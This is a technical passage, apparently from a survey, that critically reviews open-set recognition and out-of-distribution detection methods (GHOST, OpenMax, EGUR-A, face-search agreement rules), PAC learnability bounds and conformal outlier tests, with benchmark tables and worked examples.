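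Rabinowitz and colleagues call the method consistent with the theory of Bendale and Boult, in which scores must fall with distance from the class mean. But $\gamma$ need not fall, because the logit in its numerator can grow as fast as $s$ in its denominator. In an example with two features, the logits equal the features, the class means are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and every standard deviation is 1. An ordinary member of the first class at (2, −1) has $s=2$ and $\gamma=1$. The remote input (1000, 0) has $s=997$ and $\gamma=1.003$, and inputs farther out along the axis also score above 1. About 15% of the first class scores below 1, so any threshold that rejects a smaller share of that class accepts an unbounded region. The formula does not rule this out, though a real network may avoid it with suitable weights and a high enough threshold.

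The evidence for the Gaussian hypothesis is also weaker than Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest. For a transformer called MAE-H, they tested each feature in each class for normality and rejected it in 2.79% of the 1.28 million tests. They call this the expected result at 95% confidence, but they used Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false rejection in a family of tests to 5%. If the features were normal, there should be far fewer than the roughly 36,000 rejections they found. The score uses only means and standard deviations, so it can still work well on features that are not normal.

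It does work well on large networks. The table compares AUCs on MAE-H. The numbers in brackets are the rates of missed novelties at the threshold where the CCR drops to 95% of closed-set accuracy.

| Unknown images | GHOST | Softmax | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21K-P Easy | 0.84 (48%) | 0.80 (53%) | 0.75 (54%) |
| 21K-P Hard | 0.81 (53%) | 0.75 (64%) | 0.71 (64%) |
| NINCO | 0.91 (35%) | 0.83 (51%) | 0.79 (51%) |
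| OpenImage-O | 0.95 (17%) | 0.87 (39%) | 0.82 (39%) |

At a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct classifications, even the best of these methods accepts more than half of the Hard images. A k-nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better than GHOST on the Easy set, with an AUC of 0.86, but much worse on the Hard set, with 0.70. On DenseNet-121, where the normality tests failed most often, GHOST no longer had a clear lead and scored 0.77 on the Easy set, below the 0.79 of the largest logit.

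GHOST also spreads its errors more evenly over the known classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the CCR across classes by its mean, using thresholds that accept 10% of NINCO images. This ratio was 0.21 for GHOST, 0.45 for softmax and 0.50 for the largest logit. An overall false rejection rate would not show these differences.

Their comparisons also exclude OpenMax and the EVM. They cite the large-scale evaluation by Bisgin and colleagues as finding both less effective than some simple baselines.

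### OpenMax in the same test

Van den Bergh and colleagues ran OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST on the same networks but did not include the EVM. Their small test, CIFAR+50, has four known classes and 50 unknown ones. The large tests use three divisions of the ImageNet classes (P1 to P3), in which known and unknown classes are increasingly similar. The table gives AUC and OOSA in percent for networks trained only on known classes. Only the CIFAR figures are averages over several runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point on ImageNet may be due to chance.

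| Method | CIFAR+50 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 91.6 / 84.4 | 95.3 / 83.7 | 80.1 / 76.4 | 86.4 / 78.2 |
| Largest logit | 94.5 / 86.0 | 98.5 / 86.3 | 87.8 / 78.8 | 87.7 / 78.1 |
| OpenMax | 92.7 / 85.5 | 98.7 / 86.2 | 83.4 / 77.1 | 86.4 / 78.0 |
| PostMax | 92.3 / 84.0 | 98.0 / 86.6 | 88.2 / 79.4 | 88.7 / 79.1 |
| GHOST | 91.8 / 85.5 | 99.1 / 87.5 | 88.9 / 80.0 | 88.6 / 78.7 |

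OpenMax improves on softmax in three of the four tests. But the largest logit, which requires no fitting, has a higher OOSA than OpenMax in all four, though sometimes only slightly, and its AUC is lower only on P1, by 0.2 points. PostMax and GHOST add about a point on the harder ImageNet tests. On CIFAR+50, the largest logit is best, and GHOST performs very poorly at strict thresholds. When 1% of unknown inputs are accepted, GHOST's CCR is 12%, compared with 54% for softmax and 61% for the largest logit.

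These results also qualify earlier findings on the largest logit, which clearly beats softmax on P2 with a ResNet-50 but loses to it on Hiera-H and MAE-H. Cruz and colleagues report that unknown images have longer feature vectors on those larger networks, which would also inflate their logits. A designer therefore has to check which simple score suits a particular network.

Van den Bergh and colleagues tuned OpenMax for this comparison with a grid search over its tail size, the number of revised classes and the distance multiplier, keeping the values with the highest AUOSCR on validation data. They tried tails of 10, 50, 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 distances. For ordinary networks, the selected tail size was 750 on P1 and P2 and 100 on P3. An average ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images, so a tail of 750 includes more than half of the class, which is far outside the conditions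 of the limit theorems.

In each of the five trials, the small tests CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 share the same known classes but have different unknown classes.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail chosen for CIFAR+10 | 100 | 100 | 250 | 10 | 100 |
| Tail chosen for CIFAR+50 | 250 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 100 |

The best tail size changed in three of the five trials, once by a factor of ten, although the known classes stayed the same. As with the EVM, the search was tuning how much to reject rather than finding where the extremes of a known class begin.

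Real negative examples can help more than any of these scores. On P2, van den Bergh and colleagues trained a network with one extra output for images from classes outside the known set. Scored with GHOST, this network reached an AUOSCR of 72.2%, compared with 69.1% for the ordinary network. Two other training methods, Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere, push the feature vectors of negative examples towards zero. This worked well on CIFAR but could harm the classification of known classes that resembled the negatives, because the features of those classes shrank too. In a test with handwritten digits as known classes and the letters a to m as negatives, the CCR for the digit 1, which looks like the letters "i" and "l", fell as low as 58% with Objectosphere, while the ordinary network never fell below 94%.

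### Confident errors near a known class

All the methods above struggle when an unknown class resembles a known one. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) measure the share of unknown images that a rejection method still accepts among those the classifier gives a softmax confidence of at least 0.9. This matters in a system that sends only doubtful cases to a person, because confident errors would go unchecked.

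Strengthening the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, did not stop the network from accepting unknown images. On photographs of 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft variants, Chen and colleagues replaced a ResNet-50 with DINOv2, a more powerful pretrained network. With a softmax threshold, the share of known images accepted and correctly named rose from 10% to 50%, but the share of high-confidence unknowns accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%.

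They conclude that stronger encoders can amplify the risk. The comparison shows only that much better features can leave most confident errors in place, since the two systems rejected different shares of known images. The ResNet system got only one known image in ten right, and a system that rejects nearly everything will also accept few unknowns. The high-confidence group also changes with the encoder.

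Chen and colleagues compared rejection methods on DINOv2 more fairly by setting every threshold to give the same false rejection rate. Their own method, EGUR-A, tests whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class to accept the image. It measures the distance to the nearest training examples of that class, compares it with the distance to the nearest rival class, and checks how many neighbours carry the predicted label and how much closer the class's centre is than any other. The worst result determines the local risk, so good results on the other checks cannot offset it. EGUR-A then combines this risk with a measure of how far the image's features lie from the subspace that known images occupy.

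| Test | False rejections | Softmax | Largest logit | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% (10%) | 33% (14%) | 20% (12%) |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% (12%) | 47% (18%) | 7% (9%) |
| ImageNet, hard unknowns | 24% | 85% (24%) | 45% (14%) | 34% (13%) |

Each cell shows the share of high-confidence unknowns accepted, followed in brackets by the share of all unknowns accepted. EGUR-A accepts the fewest high-confidence unknowns of the three methods in every test, but softmax accepts fewer unknowns overall on birds. The high-confidence measure also puts softmax at a disadvantage by design, because it selects the unknowns with the highest softmax scores. To reach 7% on aircraft, EGUR-A falsely rejects 70% of known images, which is too many for most uses.

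Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EGUR-A, like any method applied after training, cannot separate classes that fully overlap in feature space.

### Thresholds and agreement in face search

A threshold can also fail when the known inputs change. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tested this on police-style portraits. The task is to decide whether the person in a new photograph is enrolled in a gallery, the watch-list problem of early face recognition.

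They compared three rules. The first accepts a match if its similarity score exceeds 0.495, the threshold that balanced the two error rates on sharp photographs. The second uses the correct answers to adjust the threshold for each combination of gallery and image quality. No real system could do this, so it sets an upper limit on what balanced thresholds can achieve. The third uses ten face matchers and accepts a match only if all ten return the same person as the best match. The matchers have the same architecture and training data but different starting weights.

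The table shows results for a gallery of 12,926 people with two images each. The first number in each cell is the percentage of enrolled people accepted, and the second is the percentage of strangers rejected.

| New photograph | Fixed threshold | Adjusted threshold | Agreement of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 / 99.8 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 100 / 93.9 |
| Reduced to 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0 / 100 | 89.5 / 89.2 | 84.2 / 96.7 |
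| Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9 / 100 | 64.4 / 65.1 | 33.0 / 98.4 |

Low resolution lowers the scores of true matches, so the fixed threshold rejects almost everyone. The best threshold for the smallest images is 0.322. Pangelinan and colleagues tested no extreme value method, but a curve fitted once to the extreme scores from sharp photographs would have the same weakness. Meta-recognition might work better, because it fits a new curve to the non-match scores of each input.

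Agreement matches the adjusted threshold's average accuracy on degraded images without information about their quality, but it makes different errors. At the lowest resolution, it rejects two thirds of enrolled people and accepts few strangers. When it accepts an enrolled person, it identifies them correctly at least 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the adjusted threshold at that resolution. On sharp photographs, however, it accepts 6% of strangers, compared with 0.2% for each of the two thresholds.

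The comparison favors agreement, which pools ten matchers, while each threshold uses only one. Comparing agreement with a threshold on the average of the ten scores would have been fairer. Pangelinan and colleagues also used artificial blur and pixel reduction, and their images were all of Black men.

The agreement rule is presented as needing no threshold, but the number of matchers plays a similar role. Choosing it means deciding how many missed matches to accept for each false identification avoided. In a gallery with one image per person and new photographs of 14 by 14 pixels, two matchers agree on 52% of enrolled people and reject 75% of strangers, while ten agree on 28% and reject 98%.

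## Learning bounds of the PAC kind for unknown classes

A benchmark measures how often a classifier misses novelties from the unknown classes chosen for the test. A PAC bound would put an upper limit on that rate in advance, even for classes that nobody has collected. Several such bounds exist, but each depends on an assumption that examples of known classes cannot confirm.

### What a guarantee contains

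A PAC guarantee specifies a distribution, a sample size, an error rate and a confidence level. Suppose a classifier accepts all of 300 held-out members of class B. If it falsely rejected more than 1% of B, the probability of accepting all 300 would be below $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. This gives 95% confidence that the classifier falsely rejects at most 1% of new members from the same distribution as the 300, whatever the shape of that distribution.

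Open space risk is the share of the accepted volume that lies far from the training data. This ratio is computed for a given region, so unlike a PAC bound, it does not limit an error rate at a stated sample size and confidence. It uses a uniform density over a ball as a neutral choice, not as an estimate of where unknown inputs occur.

The distribution of unknown inputs is the hardest part to specify. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) quotes Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning in 1984, on this problem. He thought it reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but perhaps not those of non-elephants.

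### An unknown class inside the accepted region

Let $A$ be the accepted region and $Q$ the distribution of an unknown class, so that the rate of missed novelties is $Q(A)$. If $Q$ is unrestricted, the unknown class can lie entirely inside any nonempty $A$, however small its volume, so $Q(A)$ can be 1.

A $Q$ chosen before training can be just as harmful as one that adapts to the classifier, so the problem remains even if real unknown classes do not adapt. If the unknown class has the same distribution as the known one, the classifier accepts both at the same rate, so the false rejection rate and the missed novelty rate add up to 1. A classifier that falsely rejects 5% of known examples then misses 95% of novelties, and more training data cannot change this. Ben-David and colleagues cite a similar remark by Natarajan from 1987 that if the distribution can be arbitrary, it can force any learning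 algorithm into an error rate close to 1.

It does not help to require that known and unknown classes never coincide. Scatter $2N$ points at random over a region. Let the known class consist of $N$ of them and the unknown class of the rest, with equal probability for each point. The learner sees $n$ examples of the known class. The position of any other point gives no clue to its class, so on unseen points the classifier accepts both classes at the same average rate. A new known input repeats a point from the training set with probability at most $n/N$. Averaged over all scatterings,

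$$\text{false rejection rate}+\text{missed novelty rate}\ \ge\ 1-\frac nN .$$

With 1,000 examples and a million points per class, the sum is at least 0.999. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that learning remains impossible even with no limit on how many examples the learner may draw.

### From volume to missed novelty

A limit on how concentrated the unknown class can be turns volume into a probability. Let $K$ be a bounded reference region and $\mu(A)$ the share of its volume that the classifier accepts. Suppose the unknown class lies in $K$ and its density $q$ is nowhere more than $M$ times the uniform density. Then

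$$Q(A)=\int_{A\cap K}q(x)\,dx\ \le\ M\,\frac{\operatorname{vol}(A\cap K)}{\operatorname{vol}(K)}=M\,\mu(A).$$

If the classifier accepts 1% of the region, it misses at most 1% of novelties when $M=1$ and at most 50% when $M=50$. The bound reaches 100% at $M=100$, so it is uninformative from there on.

A class spread evenly over a fraction $1/M$ of the region has $M$ times the uniform density. In the running example, the disc of radius 7.88 around B's centre covers 0.62% of a reference disc of radius 100 with the same centre. For an unknown class spread evenly over a disc of radius 10, $M$ is 100 and the bound is 62%. If that disc is also centred on B, the classifier misses 62% of the class, which equals the bound, so the inequality cannot be improved without further assumptions.

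The 2013 ratio gives no such bound, because it divides by the accepted volume instead of the volume of the whole region.

If the classifier accepts a ball of radius $r_A$ and the unknown class fills a ball of radius $r_Q$, the bound is $(r_A/r_Q)^d$, where $d$ is the number of features. The exponent makes the bound very sensitive to the ratio of the radii. With 16 features, the bound is 0.00002 when $r_A$ is half of $r_Q$, 0.19 when it is nine tenths of $r_Q$, and 1 when the two are equal. A designer would therefore have to know the spread of an unseen class quite precisely to use the bound.

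### The smallest region that holds a class

For any $M$, the best region is the one that takes up the smallest share of $K$ while still accepting enough of the known class. Statisticians call this a minimum-volume set. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, gave the first explicit bounds for estimating it from a finite sample.

Their method starts from a collection of candidate regions, such as all discs in the plane. Its VC dimension $V$ is the size of the largest set of points from which the candidates can pick out every subset, and for discs it is 3. Given $n$ training examples and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the method uses the tolerance

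$$\phi=\sqrt{\frac{32\,\big(V\ln n+\ln(8/\delta)\big)}{n}} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of training examples inside each candidate is within $\phi$ of the share of the whole class inside it. If the user wants to accept a share $1-\eta$ of the class, the program picks the candidate with the smallest volume among those that hold at least $1-\eta-\phi$ of the training examples.

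The proof is short. Let $G^*$ be the smallest candidate that truly holds $1-\eta$ of the class. It contains at least $1-\eta-\phi$ of the training examples, so the program considers it, and the region $\hat G$ that the program picks cannot be larger. The true share of the class in $\hat G$ can be lower than its share of the training examples by at most another $\phi$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

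$$P(\hat G)\ \ge\ 1-\eta-2\phi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu(\hat G)\ \le\ \mu(G^*) .$$

Combined with the density limit, this bounds false rejections by $\eta+2\phi$ and missed novelties by $M\mu(G^*)$. The result has the form of a PAC guarantee, but $M$ cannot be estimated from the data.

The bound requires large samples. For discs, with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\phi$ is 0.91, so the bound is useless. Reducing $2\phi$ to 0.05 takes about 2.5 million examples. If the user instead fixes a list of 1,000 candidate regions in advance, another of Scott and Nowak's bounds requires only about 8,500. These figures are for the worst-case distribution, so actual errors will usually be smaller. Scott and Nowak also show that if the collection grows at a suitable rate with the sample, volume and mass approach their best values for every distribution. Their practical versions, which use histograms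 and decision trees, are limited to low dimensions.

Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, used both one-class and two-class SVMs to estimate minimum volume sets. The two-class SVM is trained to separate the data from artificially generated points. If these points are spread evenly over the reference region, the share the classifier accepts estimates the volume of the accepted region.

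Schölkopf and colleagues had already proved a finite-sample bound for the one-class SVM in 2001. It applies to a region slightly larger than the learned one, obtained by lowering the threshold from $\rho$ to $\rho-\theta$. With high probability over the $m$ training examples, a new member of the class falls outside this region with probability at most $2k/m$ plus a term of order $(\log m)/m$. The quantity $k$ grows as $\theta$ shrinks and as the training outliers fall further short of the threshold.

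This bound limits only false rejections, and the lower threshold can admit much more space. With the Gaussian kernel and $\gamma=0.1$ from the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 increases the maximum distance of an accepted input from 4.0 to 4.8 units. In 16 dimensions, a ball with the larger radius has 18 times the volume. When Scott and Nowak wrote, nobody knew how close the one-class SVM comes to the true minimum-volume set. Vert and Vert had proved, however, that the SVM converges to a region where the density exceeds a fixed level.

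### An auxiliary unknown class

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, tried to bound the error on unknown classes without any examples of them. They combine the two error rates into the risk

$$R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{known}}(h)+\alpha\,R_{\text{unknown}}(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of unknown inputs. Since $R_{\text{unknown}}$ is not observable, they replace the real unknown class with an auxiliary one. Let $U$ be a distribution that covers the feature space, for instance a uniform one, and let $r(x)$ be the density of the known classes divided by that of $U$. The auxiliary unknown class is spread evenly, relative to $U$, over the region where $r(x)=0$. In other words, it occupies every place where known classes never occur.

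Minimising the risk for this auxiliary class also minimises it for the real unknown class under two assumptions. First, the real unknown class must have zero probability wherever the auxiliary class does. Second, the collection of classifiers must contain one that separates known from unknown perfectly, and combining that classifier with any other must give a classifier in the collection. The best classifier for the auxiliary problem then makes no errors on the auxiliary class, except on a set of probability zero. The real unknown class also has probability zero on that set, so the classifier makes no errors on the real class either.

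The argument works only if the error is exactly zero. If a classifier trained on a finite sample still accepts 1% of the auxiliary class, the real unknown class may lie entirely inside that 1%. The rate of missed novelties on the auxiliary class bounds the rate on the real class only if a constant such as $M$ limits how much denser the real class can be than the auxiliary one, and the theorem has no such constant.

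In ordinary PAC learning, one sample size must work for every distribution, but in Fang and colleagues' definition of "almost agnostic PAC" learning, it can depend on the distribution, including that of the unknown class. With enough examples, the error therefore becomes small, apart from an allowance chosen in advance, but a designer cannot tell how many examples are enough.

The bound itself has two terms:

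$$c\left(\max\Big\{1,\frac{\beta}{\tau}\Big\}+\beta\right)O_p(\sqrt\lambda)\;+\;4(1-\alpha)\,c\,\beta\;U(0<r\le2\tau).$$

Here $c$ is the largest possible loss, $\beta$ is the weight given to the auxiliary class, and $\tau$ is a cut-off below which an estimate of $r$ counts as zero. The setting $\lambda$ belongs to the method that estimates $r$. The claimed rate follows because $\sqrt\lambda$ can shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

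The other term covers the thin outer parts of the known classes, where $r$ is positive but small and the method confuses them with open space. Lowering $\tau$ reduces this term but increases $\beta/\tau$ in the first one. If $U(0<r\le2\tau)$ is proportional to $\tau$, the total shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$ even with the best choice of $\tau$. Halving the error then takes 16 times as many examples, rather than four times as many at the claimed rate.

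The conditions also contradict each other. The theorem requires $r$ to belong to the function space of a Gaussian kernel. Every function in that space is analytic, so unless it is zero everywhere, its zero set has zero volume. But the auxiliary class needs a region of positive volume where $r=0$. The formula for $\beta$ divides by $U(r=0)$, so $\beta$ is infinite if unknown inputs have any weight and, as the theorem assumes, the data have a density. A kernel whose functions can vanish on a region would remove the contradiction but probably give a slower rate.

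### AOSR in practice

Fang and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called AOSR (auxiliary open-set risk):

1. Train an ordinary network on the known classes and use its second-to-last layer as the feature space.
2. Generate three artificial points for every training example, evenly spread over that space.
3. Score the artificial points with Isolation Forest and treat the 10% that look least like known data as unknown.
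4. Train a new network on the real and artificial points, with one extra output for "unknown".

The weight of the artificial points in the last step is roughly $n\beta/n'$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $n'$ is the number of them that the network currently rejects. With 1,000 examples, $\beta=0.05$ and 10 rejections, the weight is about 5. If the network rejects no training examples, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and the weight jumps to 500,000. The rule therefore pushes the network to reject at least a few known examples.

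The evidence for the $1/\sqrt n$ rate is weak. In a two-dimensional test with 100 to 15,000 examples, Fang and colleagues found that the error stayed between $0.5/\sqrt n$ and $8/\sqrt n$. A constant error of 6% would also stay within these bounds. The error did fall nearly to zero, but the unknown inputs in this test came from a uniform distribution, much like the artificial points.

The next table gives F-measures averaged over ten known classes and one unknown class. The known classes come from CIFAR-10 (small photographs) in the first four rows and from MNIST (handwritten digits) in the others. CGDL is a 2020 method based on a generative model.

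| Unknown images | Softmax | OpenMax | CGDL | AOSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, cropped | 0.639 | 0.660 | 0.840 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet, resized | 0.653 | 0.684 | 0.832 | 0.795 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.642 | 0.657 | 0.806 | 0.839 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| Omniglot characters | 0.595 | 0.780 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| Digits with added noise | 0.801 | 0.816 | 0.887 | 0.953 |
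| Pure noise | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.859 | 0.953 |

AOSR is clearly better than OpenMax in every row. Compared with CGDL, it does best on noise and is worse on Omniglot, whose written characters resemble digits more closely than noise does. The best $\beta$ also depends on the unknown images. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.16 improved the result on Omniglot but worsened the results on both kinds of noise.

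Fang and colleagues recommend the version that uses Isolation Forest, but the theorem does not cover it because Isolation Forest scores are not estimates of $r$. On the digit tests, the average F-measure was 0.855 with the estimator from the theorem and 0.910 with Isolation Forest.

### When rejection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the question is whether one algorithm can succeed for a whole family of known and unknown distributions, with a sample size that depends only on the family. The algorithm must also work for every share $\alpha$ of unknown inputs, since the training data give no information about that share. This leads to a necessary condition:

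$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{known}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\text{unknown}}(h)\qquad\text{for every }\alpha .$$

The risk of any fixed classifier varies linearly with $\alpha$. If the best achievable risk does not, no single classifier can be close to optimal for every $\alpha$.

The condition fails when the known and unknown classes overlap. Suppose the known class is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the unknown class on $[0.8,1.8]$. Accepting the overlap adds $0.2\alpha$ to the risk and rejecting it adds $0.2(1-\alpha)$, so the lowest possible risk at $\alpha=0.5$ is 0.1. The right-hand side of the condition is 0, because each type of error can be eliminated separately: false rejections by accepting everything, and missed novelties by rejecting everything. Fang and colleagues conclude that learning is impossible over the family of all distributions.

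They then exclude overlap and find that learning is still impossible for any collection of classifiers that has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given point and can accept infinitely many points. Neural networks of a suitable size succeed on this family only if the feature space is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but AlexNet's 154,587 inputs with 256 levels each allow about $10^{372{,}000}$ different images. By the scattering argument above, the training set would have to be comparably large.

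Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results to AUC, which needs no threshold, and proved similar impossibility theorems. An algorithm may therefore be unable to learn even the right ranking, so the difficulty is not limited to choosing a threshold.

Their positive result for continuous data assumes that a mixture of half known and half unknown inputs has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ relative to a reference measure $\mu$. If the collection of classifiers also has a finite dimension and contains a perfect classifier, learning is possible at a rate close to $1/\sqrt n$.

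A short argument connects this to minimum-volume sets. Scale $\mu$ to a total of 1, and let $S$ be the true region of the known class and $A$ the smallest candidate region that contains every training example. Then $\mu(A)\le\mu(S)$. If $A$ falsely rejects a share $\varepsilon$ of the known class, whose density on $S$ is at least $2/b$, the part of $S$ outside $A$ has volume at most $b\varepsilon/2$. Because $A$ is no larger than $S$, the part of $A$ outside $S$ has at most the same volume. The density of the unknown class is at most $2b$, which corresponds to $M$ above, so

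$$Q(A)\ \le\ 2b\cdot\frac{b\,\varepsilon}{2}=b^2\varepsilon .$$

With $b=10$, a false rejection rate of 0.01% limits missed novelties to 1%. But the lower limit $1/b$ is a strong assumption, because it means known and unknown classes together fill the whole reference region.

A minimum distance between known and unknown classes is easier to interpret. If every unknown input lies more than $\tau$ from every point where known inputs can occur, a classifier can accept the balls of radius $\tau$ around its training examples without missing any novelty. The 2014 version of open space risk uses these balls to define "near", so under this assumption a classifier with zero open space risk at radius $\tau$ has a missed novelty rate of zero. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the union of balls learns the known region, and that the sample size can be fixed in advance if that region has a bounded diameter.

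Dividing space into cells with a diameter of at most $\tau$ gives an estimate of the sample size needed. The classifier can falsely reject a new member of the class only if the cell containing that member has no training example. With $C$ cells and $n$ training examples, the expected false rejection rate is therefore at most $C/(en)$. For a class 14 units wide in the plane and $\tau=2$, 100 cells cover the class, and about 3,700 examples bring the bound down to 1%. In 16 dimensions, the same calculation gives $5\times10^{24}$ examples, though data that vary in only a few directions need far fewer.

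Garov and Chaudhuri also show that learning is possible without a minimum gap if the known and unknown classes do not overlap and one of them has a density that cannot change too abruptly. They use a collection with a VC dimension of 1 to disprove the 2022 paper's conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the collection contains a perfect classifier.

### Known shapes and unlabelled samples

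Some guarantees hold for any distribution of the unknown classes but assume that the known region has a simple shape. For example, the region might be a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, with every unknown input outside it. The smallest such rectangle around the training examples then excludes every unknown input. By a standard argument, 1,753 examples are enough to keep the false rejection rate below 1% with 95% confidence in two dimensions, and about 20,700 are enough in 16 dimensions. A round class would not meet the assumption, because unknown inputs could lie in the corners of its rectangle.

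Ben-David and colleagues restate the general result from 1989. The learner accepts only the points that lie in every candidate region containing all its examples. This method works if and only if the collection of all finite intersections of candidates has a finite VC dimension, and when it fails, every other method fails too. Rectangles meet the condition because their intersections are again rectangles. Half-planes do not, although their own VC dimension is only 3, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. With half-planes, the learner accepts the convex hull of the examples. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the hull does badly when nearly all of a class lies on a circle, because almost every new member then falls outside the hull of the earlier ones.

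Ben-David and colleagues give the exact further condition that applies if the learner must choose one of the original candidates and not an intersection. They also cite Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, who show that every collection with finite VC dimension is learnable under a mild smoothness condition on the distribution. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) gives a faster algorithm for a related problem, in which the inputs are smooth relative to a Gaussian distribution and the learner also has samples from that Gaussian.

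*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli et al., 2018) guarantees a minimum detection rate for novel inputs, given an unlabelled sample that already contains the novel classes and an upper bound on their share of it. If that bound is 10%, the theorem requires about 315,000 examples in each of the clean and unlabelled samples to come within five percentage points of the target rate with 95% confidence. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of novel inputs stays the same, so it does not cover a new class that appears later.

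## Conformal tests for unknown classes

Conformal tests limit only false rejections, but they do so at any sample size and without assuming a particular distribution for the known classes. They replace the fitted tail curve with a count of held-out scores.

### The rank of a new distance

Split the labelled data in two, train the classifier on one part, and keep the other $n$ examples for calibration. Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be their scores, with larger values meaning more unusual, and let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of a new input. The conformal p-value is

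$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n: S_i\ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

The scores are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as it does for independent draws from one distribution. If the new input comes from the known classes and there are no ties, its score is then equally likely to be the largest, the second largest, and so on down to the smallest of the $n+1$. The p-value is therefore equally likely to take each of the values $1/(n+1),2/(n+1),\dots,1$, and

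$$P(p\le\alpha)=\frac{\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

Ties can only raise the p-value. A program that rejects whenever $p\le\alpha$ thus has an average false rejection rate of at most $\alpha$.

This argument holds whatever the score measures. The score could be the distance to the class mean in OpenMax, one minus the largest inclusion value in the Extreme Value Machine, or a network's largest logit with the sign reversed. The gap in the OpenMax proof and the poor fit of a Weibull curve therefore don't affect the argument. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point out that the quality of the score affects only how many anomalies the test finds. If the score is a random number, the test still rejects 5% of known inputs, as intended, but it misses 95% of unknown ones.

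The scoring rule must be fixed before calibration. Training examples pull the class mean towards themselves, so their distances to it are slightly too short. The leave-one-out cut-offs of the GPD classifier reduce this problem but don't give an exact guarantee. Calibration examples must also go through the same steps as new inputs. A conformal version of OpenMax can keep means computed from correctly classified images, but it must calibrate on held-out images including misclassified ones, because nobody can filter new inputs by whether they were classified correctly.

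With 99 held-out distances and $\alpha=0.05$, the program rejects an input if $1+\#\{i:S_i\ge S_{n+1}\}$ is at most 5. This happens when at most four held-out distances are at least as large as the new one, so the program rejects any input whose distance exceeds the fifth largest held-out distance.

### The rate for one calibration sample

The 5% is an average over calibration samples, but a designer has only one sample and uses its fifth-largest distance as the threshold for every future input. If that distance happens to be short, the false rejection rate stays too high for as long as the system runs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) starts from a known result about how this rate varies between calibration samples. If the calibration scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, the false rejection rate follows a Beta distribution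 with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell=\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor$.

In the example the parameters are 5 and 95, which gives a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{5\times95}{100^2\times101}}=0.022 .$$

About 44% of calibration samples give a true rate above 5%, about 10% give one above 7.9%, and 2.5% give one above 10%.

A designer who needs only one threshold can correct for this by choosing a smaller $\ell$. With $\ell=2$, the program rejects only inputs beyond the second-largest distance. The true rate of false rejections is then at most 5% for 96% of calibration samples, which is a PAC guarantee. The drawbacks are an average rate of 2% instead of 5% and a larger accepted region.

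Bates and colleagues wanted a correction that holds for all thresholds at once, so that users can apply further statistical procedures to the p-values. The true rate at level $i/(n+1)$ behaves like the $i$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform draws from $[0,1]$. Their method chooses ceilings $b_1\le\dots\le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $n$ sorted draws lie below their ceilings, and it replaces the p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration sample, the corrected p-values are valid at every threshold.

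Several inequalities can supply the ceilings. Bates and colleagues recommend one that keeps the smallest p-values small, since the program's rejections depend on those. With 1,000 calibration scores and $\delta=0.1$, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible one from 0.001 to 0.0046. The correction is severe for small samples. With 99 scores, the two smallest p-values, 0.01 and 0.02, become about 0.046 and 0.059, so a test at the 5% level rejects an input only if its distance exceeds all 99 held-out distances.

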